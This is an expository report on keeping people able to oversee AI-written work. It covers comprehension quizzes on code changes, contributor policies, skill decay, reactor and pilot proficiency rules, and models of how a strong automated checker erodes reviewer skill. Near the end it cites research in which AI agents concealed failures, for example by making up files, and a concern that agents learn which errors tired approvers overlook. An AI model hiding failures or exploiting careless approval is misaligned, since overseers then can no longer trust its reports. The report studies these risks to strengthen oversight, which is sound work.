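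### Trials with weaker results

Students in an earlier study had to engage with AI-written code in similar ways, but their learning did not clearly improve. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared seven methods with simply giving students the code and an explanation. In one method, which was very close to Sankaranarayanan's gate, students had to answer three to five short questions about parts of the code before they could use it. An AI model marked their answers, and students who failed a question three times saw the correct answer and moved on.

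In the first experiment, 82 students each practiced with one method and then wrote two similar programs without AI. None of the methods led to significantly better results than just receiving the code. The students who just received it averaged 31.5 points, while the best-performing group, which had to work out each step before seeing the next line of code, averaged 58.3. With only ten or eleven students in each group, even a gap this large could be due to chance.

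In another method tested in that experiment, the AI put three or four errors into its code for students to find. Six of the eleven students who tried this said the errors confused them, and the group reported significantly more frustration than students who just received the code. Planted errors may be better for testing competent reviewers than for teaching beginners.

In the second experiment, 42 students used three methods in turn and then filled in missing lines in related programs.

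| Method | Average score afterwards | Average time with the AI's code |
|---|---|---|
| Received the code and an explanation | 57.6 | 8 minutes |
| Worked out each step before seeing its code | 55.0 | 14 minutes |
| Predicted what the code would do and explained parts of it | 64.3 | 21 minutes |

The differences in time were significant, but the differences in scores were not. These students had only one short practice task and one main task with each method, which may have been too little to affect their scores. The comparison condition was also stronger than in Sankaranarayanan's trial, because students who just received the code were doing a learning exercise and could move on when they felt they understood it.

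The two studies also used different tests. Sankaranarayanan's participants repaired the same program they had explained, while these students worked on other programs. Explaining a piece of work may help people oversee that piece without improving their general skill much. If so, an employer who requires explanations before accepting AI work would need to test general skill separately.

Eleftheriou and colleagues tried something similar outside programming. They asked 85 people, mostly students, to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle with either an ordinary chatbot or one of three alternatives. One alternative was designed to get people to explain things in their own words. Its users averaged 2.36 out of 3 for understanding the concept, versus 1.90 with the ordinary chatbot. This difference was not quite significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073), and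 the same was true of the difference in puzzle scores.

A chatbot that gave hints significantly improved results on the puzzle, but not on the concept. People with the ordinary chatbot scored lowest on both tasks, yet they rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5. People who feel they understand are unlikely to volunteer to explain their work, so the explanation may have to be compulsory to reach those who need it most.

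### Learning modes in coding assistants

Some coding assistants have optional modes meant to help users learn as they work. In 2025, Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, a "Learning" style, in which the assistant leaves small pieces of code for the user to write, and an "Explanatory" style, in which it comments on its choices. The research on self-explanation suggests that the Learning style is more likely to help, because users of the Explanatory style only have to read.

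Neither style ensures an explanation before AI work is accepted. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a style gives the assistant instructions but does not guarantee that it will always follow them. A rule that must always hold belongs in a "hook", a command that runs automatically at a fixed point. Users can also switch styles, and are most likely to do so when in a hurry.

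There appears to be no published trial of either style. Bastani and colleagues' results with an AI tutor give some reason for optimism, but their participants were students, not employees trying to finish a task.

### Quizzes on code changes

Programmers have built simpler checks for everyday work. They usually propose a change to shared code in a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the project. *PR Quiz*, by the programmer dkamm, describes a 2025 tool that quizzes the reviewer. When the reviewer approves a change of at least 100 lines, an AI model writes multiple-choice questions about it, and the reviewer has ten minutes and three attempts to pass. A team can change these limits.

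A 2026 tool called Commit Comprehension Gate questions the author instead. IslandBytes explains in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* that Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about the change, and nobody can merge it until the author has answered all three correctly. Only the author can answer, but they can try as often as they like. The tool typically costs five to ten cents per pull request.

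Unlimited attempts make this gate easy to pass by guessing. Three questions with four options each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sets of answers, and a patient author can try them all. With only three attempts at the same questions, an author who guesses blindly has a 3 in 64 chance of passing, or about 5%.

Commit Comprehension Gate also stores the correct answers in a hidden part of the comment that contains the questions. It encodes them in base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. This hides the answers from a casual reader, but a person or an AI agent could open the comment's source and decode them in seconds.

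An author or reviewer could ask an AI for the answers to either quiz, as several programmers pointed out in the discussion of *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*, where dkamm presented the tool. Another said a programmer could submit a change that removes the quiz, and someone replied that a team could require a person to review any such change. Others doubted that an AI model would always know the correct answers. But one commenter wanted the quiz for human-written code as well, because when a bug appeared in a former colleague's work, neither of the people who had approved it could explain what the code did.

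Multiple-choice questions also lose much of what might make a gate useful for learning, because people only have to recognize the right answer. The research on self-explanation concerns people who produce an explanation themselves. Sankaranarayanan's result is therefore not evidence that these quizzes work.

Questions about the consequences of a change are better than questions about what a line says. Another tool, sphinx-ci, gives sample questions of this kind. One asks what will happen to existing users if the number of times a program retries a failed operation is cut from three to zero. Such a change may take only one line, so PR Quiz would skip it under its usual 100-line minimum. An employer should decide which work needs an explanation by the harm a mistake could do rather than by its length.

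Another sample question is what risk a new part of the program creates by not checking who is using it. The question already identifies the problem, and finding it was the hard part. The question may prevent a bad change, but a correct answer does not show that the reviewer would have noticed the problem alone.

An engineer at the software company Mergify was accepting so much AI-written code that they no longer knew how their own program behaved, so they built themselves a quiz. They got only three of the first ten questions right. Each day they answer one question based on the program's test suite. This is closer to retrieval practice than a quiz taken with the code change on the screen, and the answers can be checked against the tests, so grading does not depend only on an AI's judgment.

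| Method | Who answers | What they must do | Evidence on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan's gate | The person who requested the code | Explain why the code works, until a model accepts the explanation | Better repairs in one trial with 78 novices |
| Questions before use, in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* | The student | Answer three to five short questions, with three attempts at each | No significant gain in an experiment with 82 students |
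| PR Quiz | The reviewer | Pass a multiple-choice quiz, usually within three attempts | None reported |
| Commit Comprehension Gate | The author | Answer three multiple-choice questions, with unlimited attempts | None reported |
| Claude Code's Learning style | The user | Write small pieces of the code | No published trial found |

An oral version would avoid several of these weaknesses. Before the marketing manager approves the email analysis, a colleague could ask a couple of questions about it. The manager would have to answer without the assistant, and the colleague could follow up if an answer was vague. This might take five minutes. Nobody has tested this kind of oral check against a typed one, but it includes both the explanation and the feedback that may have helped Sankaranarayanan's participants.

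### Rules that make people answer for AI work

A rule can also require people to understand AI work without testing them every time. LLVM, a large open-source project that makes tools for building programming languages, allows contributors to use AI but treats whoever submits a contribution as its author. Under the *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors must read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to look at it, and they "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". The policy advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand.

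Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Coding* that other projects have different rules. The Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted work, while the Rust project bans "vibecoded" contributions. Vibe coding means judging AI-written code by whether it runs, without reading it. Michels and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition, under which code that someone has reviewed, tested and understood is not vibe-coded, even if an AI wrote every line. Under this definition, Rust's ban depends on whether someone understands the code, not on whether AI wrote it. Linux's labels do not show reviewers whether the contributor understands the code.

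Many rules are vague. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined the AI policies of open-source projects and found that 74% explicitly require human involvement and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects ask for disclosure only if the AI's share is "significant" or "meaningful", without defining those terms. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), another study of such policies, argues that projects that allow AI should say how much human involvement they expect and who is accountable. Counting the rules does not show whether contributors follow them or understand their work better as a result.

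*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 people who had reviewed AI-written changes. They wanted to know that a person had verified the code and would take responsibility for maintaining it, and did not consider passing tests or plausible explanations sufficient. This is sensible because AI assistants can write the explanation as well as the code.

Requiring a human to review the work is not enough either. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) argues that companies can no longer assume that someone who has reviewed code understands it, because a junior engineer with AI can now produce code faster than a senior engineer can check it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use AI agents, supports this. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' code, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking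 code. Half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes.

A company could extend a version of LLVM's rule from code to all AI work. Anyone who approves work would have to be able to answer a colleague's questions about it without the assistant. For low-risk work, occasional questions may be enough. For high-risk work, a colleague should always question the approver before the company relies on the work, focusing on the assumptions and decisions that could do the most harm if wrong.

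## How often to re-examine and what to do after a failure

A marketing manager who can explain an AI-written analysis this year may struggle with a similar one next year, especially if the assistant does all the analysis in between. How soon the employer should re-examine the manager depends on how fast people lose skills they do not use. Psychologists have studied this since the early twentieth century, but much of their evidence comes from physical tasks.

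### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined 178 results from studies that trained people in a task and tested them again after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduces their figures and repeats the analysis for skills that involve physical movement, using studies from the same era. Both analyses measure the loss of skill in standard deviations. After a loss of one standard deviation, someone who was average at the end of training performs at about the 16th percentile of the original group.

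| Time without practice | Loss, all tasks (Arthur and colleagues) | Results | Loss of accuracy, physical tasks (Tatel) | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 | 0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 | 0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 | 1.12 | 6 |
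| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 | 2.51 | 7 |

(Tatel's top row also includes gaps of less than a day.)

In Arthur and colleagues' table, people seem to lose more skill in a week than in two months, probably because each row combines different studies of different tasks and some rows contain very few results. The table is good evidence that people lose a lot of skill after six months or more, but an employer can't use it to decide whether to re-examine after three months or six.

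Tatel then analyzed a much larger collection of studies, from 457 sources, and estimated that accuracy fell by a steady 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that mixed the two each fell by 0.06. Including a small loss that appears almost immediately, the predicted fall in accuracy is 0.48 standard deviations after three months, 0.72 after six and 1.18 after a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of this research, estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed scores.

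The results varied widely around these averages. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy, and nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week.

Mental skills may fade faster than physical ones, as Arthur and colleagues found. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another analysis of many studies, associates greater cognitive demands with greater loss, although it describes the loss on complex tasks as modest. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020), a review by Vlasblom and colleagues, covers 40 studies, all but one medical. Most of the studies found that competence declined over time, and novices who did not practice after their training lost it fastest. An employer should therefore re-examine newcomers sooner than experienced staff. Vlasblom and colleagues could not say how often people need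 refresher training and called for more research.

### Why nobody knows the rate for overseeing AI

Tatel included only tests that required a physical action. Reciting a procedure aloud did not qualify, so Tatel would have excluded an oral examination of someone who oversees AI.

The people in these studies had also mostly stopped doing the task. A manager who oversees an AI assistant still reads analyses every day and decides whether to approve them. This may keep some skills fresh, such as spotting an implausible total, while others fade, such as deciding which customers to compare. Studies of complete disuse cannot measure how much this partial practice helps.

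The task also changes. When a company switches AI models, the new one may make different mistakes, and a reviewer may catch fewer of them without having lost any skill. Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes an experiment that could measure how quickly reviewers lose skill, but says that this work remains to be done.

### What reactor operators have to do

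American nuclear reactor operators need both recent practice and regular tests. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in August 2026, requires an operator to work in that role for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers, before resuming normal duties. The tour and handovers should help restore the awareness of the plant's current state that Bainbridge described.

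Operators also take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle, which can last up to two years. In the operating test, they must show that they understand and can perform the necessary actions. The standard training program includes yearly practice for events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and practice every two years for a malfunction in an automatic system that helps control the nuclear reaction.

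Some of this practice resembles an oral examination. When a plant runs an emergency exercise at its real control panel, the operators discuss what they would do and do not have to touch the controls. This discussion does not replace the annual operating test.

An operator who fails may have to complete extra training, and show proof of it, before returning to licensed duties. The plant must keep the examination answers and a record of any extra training until the operator's license is due for renewal. It must also use the results to decide what to teach, so later lectures focus more on topics that many operators get wrong.

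Some of these requirements may change. In September 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules that would add flexibility for licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

Gan and Gan suggest that organizations with human checkers adopt the same three elements: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours. This is sensible because a reviewer can spend 56 hours a quarter approving work without looking at it closely.

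### What airline pilots have to do

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the preceding 90 days. This rule does little to ensure that pilots practice skills for the rest of a flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, which the 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had trouble doing.

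Airlines also check pilots' proficiency more broadly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a proficiency check or approved simulator training every six months for captains and every 12 months for other pilots. It bars pilots who fail a check from flying for the airline until they pass one.

These checks can but don't have to include oral questioning. *Appendix F to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations calls for an "equipment examination (oral or written)" on the aircraft's systems and on normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. The examiner must relate the questions closely to the flying part of the check but may not ask them during the maneuvers. The examiner can accept an examination that the pilot took in ground training within the last six months. In a separate part of the check, pilots inspect the aircraft and briefly explain why they inspect each item. The Code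 requires a written or oral knowledge test every 12 months for certain smaller commercial operators.

Neither profession relies on questioning alone, and an employer could also combine a viva with a practical test, such as one with planted errors. A short viva can't cover everything, so the employer could rotate the topics and never skip an important one twice in a row. This would borrow from a rule about circling approaches, in which a pilot flies around an airport to reach the right runway. If local conditions prevent the maneuver, the examiner can leave it out, but not in two checks in a row.

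### The FAA's call for more manual flying

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. It cited an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a working group from government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practice.

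In 2016, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used and monitored automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. As Gan and Gan recount, the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. It therefore could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

An employer who only encourages people to do some work without AI will have the same problem. A simple log of the date, the task and whether anyone checked the result would help. The employer should also schedule the practice, because people who are short of time will probably skip voluntary practice first.

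### How much skill to keep in reserve

An employer may plan to retrain people once a problem appears, but those people will keep approving work until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much spare skill an organization needs to cover this delay. In their example, the minimum acceptable skill level is 1 and people lose 10% of their skill each period. Training that starts now first helps four periods later, so the organization has to rely on existing skill until then.

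People who start at 1 will fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have at least 1 left after three periods, they must start at

1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

Gan and Gan assumed all of these inputs for illustration. The reserve needed is smaller if some training is already under way, or if people regain skill in the meantime by checking work without AI.

Gan and Gan calculate skill by squaring the sensitivity index d′ and subtracting what someone without the relevant training would score, which is 0.25 in their example. They square d′ because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. A viva mark does not measure skill in this sense. SOLO levels, for example, are categories, so losing 10% of one would be meaningless.

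Suppose an employer wants reviewers to catch at least half of all errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of sound work. This requires a d′ of 1.645, so the minimum skill is 1.645² − 0.25 ≈ 2.46. Multiplying by 1.372 gives a starting level of about 3.37, which corresponds to catching 60% of errors. Reviewers who started at exactly 50% would catch about 41% three periods later.

### Choosing an interval

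An employer can use the same reasoning to decide when to test reviewers again. Retraining starts only after a test reveals the need for it, so reviewers must still have their full reserve on the day of the test. If each period is a month, the employer can choose the longest interval that satisfies this condition:

current skill × (1 − monthly loss)^(months until the next test + 3) ≥ minimum skill

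The table gives the result in whole months for an employer whose reviewers must always catch at least half of errors.

| Errors caught now | 5% monthly loss | 10% monthly loss | 20% monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 4 months | Retrain now | Reserve already too small |
| 73% | 10 months | 3 months | Retrain now |
| 87% | 18 months | 7 months | 1 month |

The employer chooses the minimum and can measure current skill by planting errors. The four-month retraining delay is an assumption, which the employer can replace with a figure from its own training records. The table also assumes that reviewers get no useful practice between tests, that they keep wrongly rejecting 5% of sound work, and that an untrained person would score 0.25.

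The monthly loss is the weakest input. Reviewers' skill would halve in about six and a half months at a loss of 10% a month, and in about 13 and a half at 5%. These half-lives are close to the estimates for accuracy and speed in physical tasks, but those studies measured skill on a different scale. If d′ itself halved in six and a half months, its square would fall by about 19% a month, so the 20% column is plausible.

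Reviewers' current skill is also uncertain, because even a 200-case test gives only a rough estimate of d′. The table is therefore better used for a team's combined results than for setting a precise re-examination date for each person.

An employer with no figures yet could start with six months, the interval for airline captains. At a monthly loss of 10%, that interval would be safe only for reviewers who now catch at least about 82% of errors, so the employer should test weaker reviewers and newcomers sooner. If scores hold up over several tests on new cases, the employer can lengthen the interval. It can also use the retests to roughly estimate its own reviewers' rate of loss, provided it has recorded how much they practiced between tests.

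Some events justify an earlier examination. Someone who returns from several months' leave has probably had no practice, and someone who moves to another department may face unfamiliar errors. The employer should also re-examine people when it introduces a new AI model that makes different mistakes.

These intervals are for general skill, and do not replace a colleague's questions about each piece of high-risk work.

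### After a failed examination

The most urgent problem after a failure may be the work itself. If the marketing manager can't explain the email analysis, perhaps no one competent has checked it. Another person should review it before the company spends money on the next email. If the company has already acted on the analysis, someone should also review a few of the manager's other recent approvals.

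The employer then has to consider whether the result is right, since repeated examinations give a competent person more chances to fail by mistake. If examiners wrongly fail competent candidates one time in ten, a competent person examined twice a year has a 65% chance of failing at least once in five years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a different examiner retests everyone who fails, with new questions, the chance of failing both an examination and its retest in that time drops to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming the two examiners' mistakes are independent. The manager should not approve similar work alone while waiting for the retest.

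If the failure stands, the right response depends on its cause.

| Likely cause | Response | Sign that it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not follow this piece of work | Study it and explain it again | Good answers to new questions about it |
| It is unclear whether the person has the skill | Redo the doubtful part without AI | A correct result, with reasons |
| The person has lost the skill | Regular practice without AI | Better results on unfamiliar cases |
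| The person never learned the skill | Training, then a supervised return | Sound decisions without prompting from the supervisor |
| The person has the skill but defers to the AI | Supervised return | More planted errors caught in everyday work |
| The person struggles with only one kind of work | Narrower authority to approve | Good results on that kind of work after training |

No study appears to compare these responses among people who oversee AI, so an employer has to rely on reasoning and on evidence from other settings.

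**Explaining the work again** is the least demanding response. It is enough for a manager who approved the email analysis after reading only its summary, as long as the examiner changes the questions so that the manager can't pass by memorizing answers to the old ones. Sankaranarayanan's participants often needed a second attempt too, so one failure should not alarm anyone. But if the same manager often needs a second attempt, the employer should ask whether the manager has enough time to read the work.

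**Redoing the work unaided** takes longer but reveals more. The manager could redo only part of the analysis. For example, the examiner could provide customers' spending before and after the email and ask the manager to estimate the email's effect, using a spreadsheet but no AI assistant. A manager who does this well has the skill and probably failed the examination because they did not read the analysis carefully. A poor result is harder to interpret, because people who have just lost access to AI may give up early, as some did in the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues.

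**A supervised return** lets the manager work while someone else remains responsible for the decision. The manager should write down a verdict on each analysis before hearing the supervisor's. Otherwise the manager may defer to the supervisor instead of the AI. A fixed period, like the reactor operators' 40 hours, is easy to administer, but an employer should preferably end supervision once the manager has judged enough varied cases well, including some with planted errors.

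**Narrower authority** limits the damage a person's weakness can cause without taking away all their work. A reactor operator's license covers only a particular plant and particular controls. The marketing manager could likewise keep approving the wording of emails but not analyses that claim an email increased sales. This works only if someone else is qualified to approve those analyses. If nobody is, the company should delay any decision that depends on them or hire outside help.

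Regular practice without AI is the most natural remedy for skill atrophy, and the studies of pilots give it some support. The manager could analyze one small campaign a month unaided and then compare the result with an expert's, since someone who practices without feedback may repeat the same mistake. Gan and Gan cite an analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Practice on prepared cases may therefore replace some unaided work, but the employer should test whether it helps people catch errors in new cases.

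If a whole team does badly, the employer can ask reviewers to be more cautious until retraining takes effect. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, reviewers catch 50% of errors when they wrongly reject 5% of sound work, but 78.9% when they wrongly reject 20%. This requires no extra skill, but it creates more work for whoever rechecks the rejected items, so it is only a temporary solution. A team-wide failure may also mean that the questions were poor or that people had too much to review, and retraining would solve neither problem.

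### Using results for pay or dismissal

There appears to be no direct evidence on what happens when employers tie pay or dismissal to vivas about AI work. A manager's most useful answer may be "I don't understand why it compares these two groups", because the company can then fix the analysis and teach the manager. But if that answer costs the manager a bonus, the manager has a reason to bluff. The agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study admitted to weaker understanding, but they didn't risk their jobs by doing so.

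High stakes may also lead people, before the examination, to avoid approving difficult work, conceal how much they used AI or warn colleagues about the questions. People have a reason to study, but also to study only what the examiner is likely to ask. Examiners may become less honest too if failing a colleague could get that person fired. The pass rate would then rise even if nobody understood more.

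If failing has no consequences, however, busy people may not prepare, and a person who repeatedly fails could go on approving dangerous work. Under the reactor and airline rules, failing a test affects whether a person may do the work, and employers can apply the same principle. They can withdraw or narrow a manager's authority, provide training and examine the manager again, without using a single result in a pay review.

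This separation is never complete. Someone who mostly approves AI work will reasonably fear for their job after losing the right to approve it. The employer can reduce this fear by explaining the consequences in advance, keeping the person's pay unchanged during retraining, and sharing the person's detailed answers only with those who need them to teach. It could also hold practice vivas whose results never reach the person's manager, so that people can admit confusion safely.

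If a person still can't do an essential part of the job after training, the employer may have to move or dismiss them. A 15-minute viva is far too unreliable for that decision. The employer would need results from several pieces of work and several examiners, as well as evidence from everyday reviews, and the person would need a way to appeal. The employer should treat dishonesty separately from a lack of understanding. A manager who admits to not understanding an analysis needs help, but secretly reading an assistant's answers aloud during a viva gives the company a reason to distrust the manager's other approvals.

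## What regular checks would add to human oversight

A marketing manager who passes an oral exam can still approve a faulty AI analysis the next day. Passing shows only that the manager understood the work the examiner asked about. To stop a faulty analysis, the manager also needs the time to review it, the willingness to disagree with the AI, and the power to block it.

### From understanding to intervention

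*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list. People oversee an AI system effectively if and only if they have causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about the system and the situation), self-control (they direct their own actions) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. The list does not include time, but a manager needs time to gain epistemic access to a particular piece of work.

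Some invented figures show how much better understanding could contribute. Suppose an analysis contains a serious error. The manager has time to look at it properly 70% of the time and, having looked, recognizes the error 60% of the time. A manager who recognizes it objects 80% of the time, and the company acts on 90% of objections. The chance that the company stops the analysis is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

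If examinations and training raised the 60% to 100%, the chance would rise to about 0.50. Half of the errors would still get through.

Of the conditions that human oversight depends on, understanding has the most experimental evidence. Programmers found fewer planted changes in code they had produced with AI than in code they had written by hand, and novices who had to explain AI-written code were better at repairing it. But both experiments gave people time to search, told them that something was wrong, and let them act on what they found, so neither tested the other conditions.

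The evidence on time comes mostly from self-reports, such as the survey in which most developers who used AI agents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that poor working conditions can also reduce overseers' motivation and attention.

There is much more research on willingness to disagree, and it is discouraging. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also show automation bias and that training and instructions have not prevented it. There is no reason to expect a viva to do better than training. Changing how people make the decision is more promising. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think as they decide can reduce overreliance on AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could also make overseers more motivated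 to do it well.

An employer can check the last link, power, without an experiment by looking up what happened the last few times somebody objected to AI work. If the company sent an email despite the manager's objection, the manager has little power, regardless of the job description.

Planting an error in a routine analysis tests the whole chain of review. If nobody stops the analysis, a short oral examination soon afterwards can help explain why. A manager who can't explain the error even when the examiner points to the right sentence did not understand the work. One who spots it immediately in the examination probably lacked the time to look earlier or trusted the AI too much. If a manager had noticed the error but kept quiet, the employer should find out what made it hard to object, rather than provide more training in statistics.

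### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Companies can also have software check the AI's work, which makes human skill seem less necessary. Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organization whose human reviewers work with an automated checker that sometimes fails. In each period, the organization decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to buy. It tries to minimize the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors.

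The simulation compares three organizations that differ only in how informative their checker is. The table shows the share of errors each organization detects before and after its checker fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | While it works | When it first fails | After 5 more periods | After 10 more periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
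| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization gives its reviewers no routine practice, and they are not much better at detecting errors than people without the relevant training, who would detect 12.6% of them. The organization starts rebuilding the reviewers' skill as soon as the checker fails, but they need several periods to recover.

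This happens because extra skill adds little when the checker already catches almost everything. For reviewers with the middle organization's level of skill, the paper's formula implies that one more unit of skill would raise detection from 72.0% to 78.7% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with the best one. The same unit would raise detection from 50% to 61% during a failure, but failures take up only a fifth of the time. Practice costs the same whichever checker is used, so the organization with the best checker stops paying for it.

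Gan and Gan chose the model's inputs for illustration. Reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work and lose 15% of their skill each period unless they practice or train. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing by the next period, and a failed one has a 12% chance of working again. They also assume that a failed checker provides no information, that everyone knows it has failed, and that errors are no more common than usual. The 21.5% figure is a worst case because it follows a long stretch without failures. Averaged over all simulated failures, the organization with the best checker detects about 28% of errors in the first period.

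The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill, and their organization pays for all the harm from missed errors. If the middle organization paid for only 30% of the harm, it would detect 23% of errors when its checker first failed, instead of 50%. A company whose customers suffer most of the damage therefore has even less reason to maintain its reviewers' skill.

The result depends on people adding useful evidence while the checker is working properly. If people mattered only when it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Some tools also make expert judgment more valuable, for example by producing results that only an expert can interpret. Nobody has yet tested whether real organizations behave like those in the model.

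### What a minimum requirement changes

The organization with the best checker is still better off on average, missing 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest. It misses more during failures, 41.3% compared with 23.0%, but failures are rare enough that its better results the rest of the time outweigh this. When all three organizations start with equally skilled reviewers, the cost per period, in the model's units, is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the best. Managers who look only at average cost would conclude that everything was going well.

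Suppose instead that the organization must always be able to detect at least 50% of errors if its checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, this requirement adds no cost because the reviewers already have the skill. With the best checker, it adds 0.106 per period, or about 15%, for a total cost of 0.807, which is still much lower than the total with the middle checker. An organization can therefore have both an excellent checker and competent reviewers, but in this model it would not keep the reviewers competent unless required to.

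A minimum also means that nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is hard when failures are rare. It protects against errors that tend to occur when the checker fails, as when a software update both disables the checker and introduces new faults.

An organization can also protect itself without relying on people. A second checker may be good enough, or the organization may be able to wait. For example, if the checker for the email analysis fails, the marketing manager can usually postpone the email for a week, so the company may need little human skill in reserve. A hospital that has to treat a patient tonight may need much more.

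To enforce a minimum standard, an employer has to test reviewers without the checker, for example by planting errors for them to find, because their results with it will look excellent even as their skill fades. In a viva, an examiner can also ask a manager what they would look at first if the checker stopped working that afternoon, since a manager who has no answer is not ready to take over.

### How overseeing AI may wear people down

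Gan and Gan describe organizations that lose skill because they decide to save money on practice. Mitchell and colleagues think that the work of overseeing AI agents also "degrades the overseer."

Someone who uses an AI agent has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal. They have to approve its actions, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee what might go wrong. Most of the agent's requests are harmless, so the person gets used to approving them quickly. They then look for evidence and consider alternatives less often, and get worse at both. People also find it hard to switch from quick, habitual thinking to careful analysis in the middle of a task. They are therefore least prepared for the unusual requests that most need their attention.

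Mitchell and colleagues worry that careless approval could also make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve any plan with a confident summary, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries, which make the next plan even easier to approve without thinking. An agent could also learn which failures people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files.

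Research supports several of these steps, but the studies covered different tools and groups of people, and nobody has observed the whole cycle in one workplace. It is also unclear whether overseeing AI is harmful in itself or only when people do it passively. In the Copilot experiment, for instance, the students who kept returning to their code understood it better than the others.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. The table groups the main ones by the step in the process that each would strengthen.

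| What the overseer needs | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Regular practice without AI; questions at important moments, such as what an approval assumes |
| Time and attention | Fewer approval requests; related actions grouped into one review; breaks and rotation |
| Willingness to disagree | Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's; no targets for volume; overseers who gain nothing from approving |
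| Power to stop the work | Agents that wait for explicit approval before a consequential step |

Regular checks would also monitor the overseers. If a reviewer spends less and less time on each request but approves just as many, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, they may no longer be paying attention. Employers could plant known errors among the requests and give anyone who misses them a break, a different task or retraining.

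Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also learn to game the measure, for instance by leaving a page open longer before approving it. A viva is harder to game but takes everyone far more time, so an employer could use the monitoring data to decide whom to examine.

### Will people adapt?

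One objection is that these problems are temporary. People learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn when to trust agents. Many of the experiments on AI and understanding tested people after only an hour or two with a particular tool, before they had much chance to learn its weaknesses. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which lasted much longer, found no significant loss of skill.

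Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while its plan is still in progress. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. This is persuasive, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next. They cite users' reports of difficulty concentrating and measurements of brain activity in people writing essays, but this evidence does not show that the effects will last.

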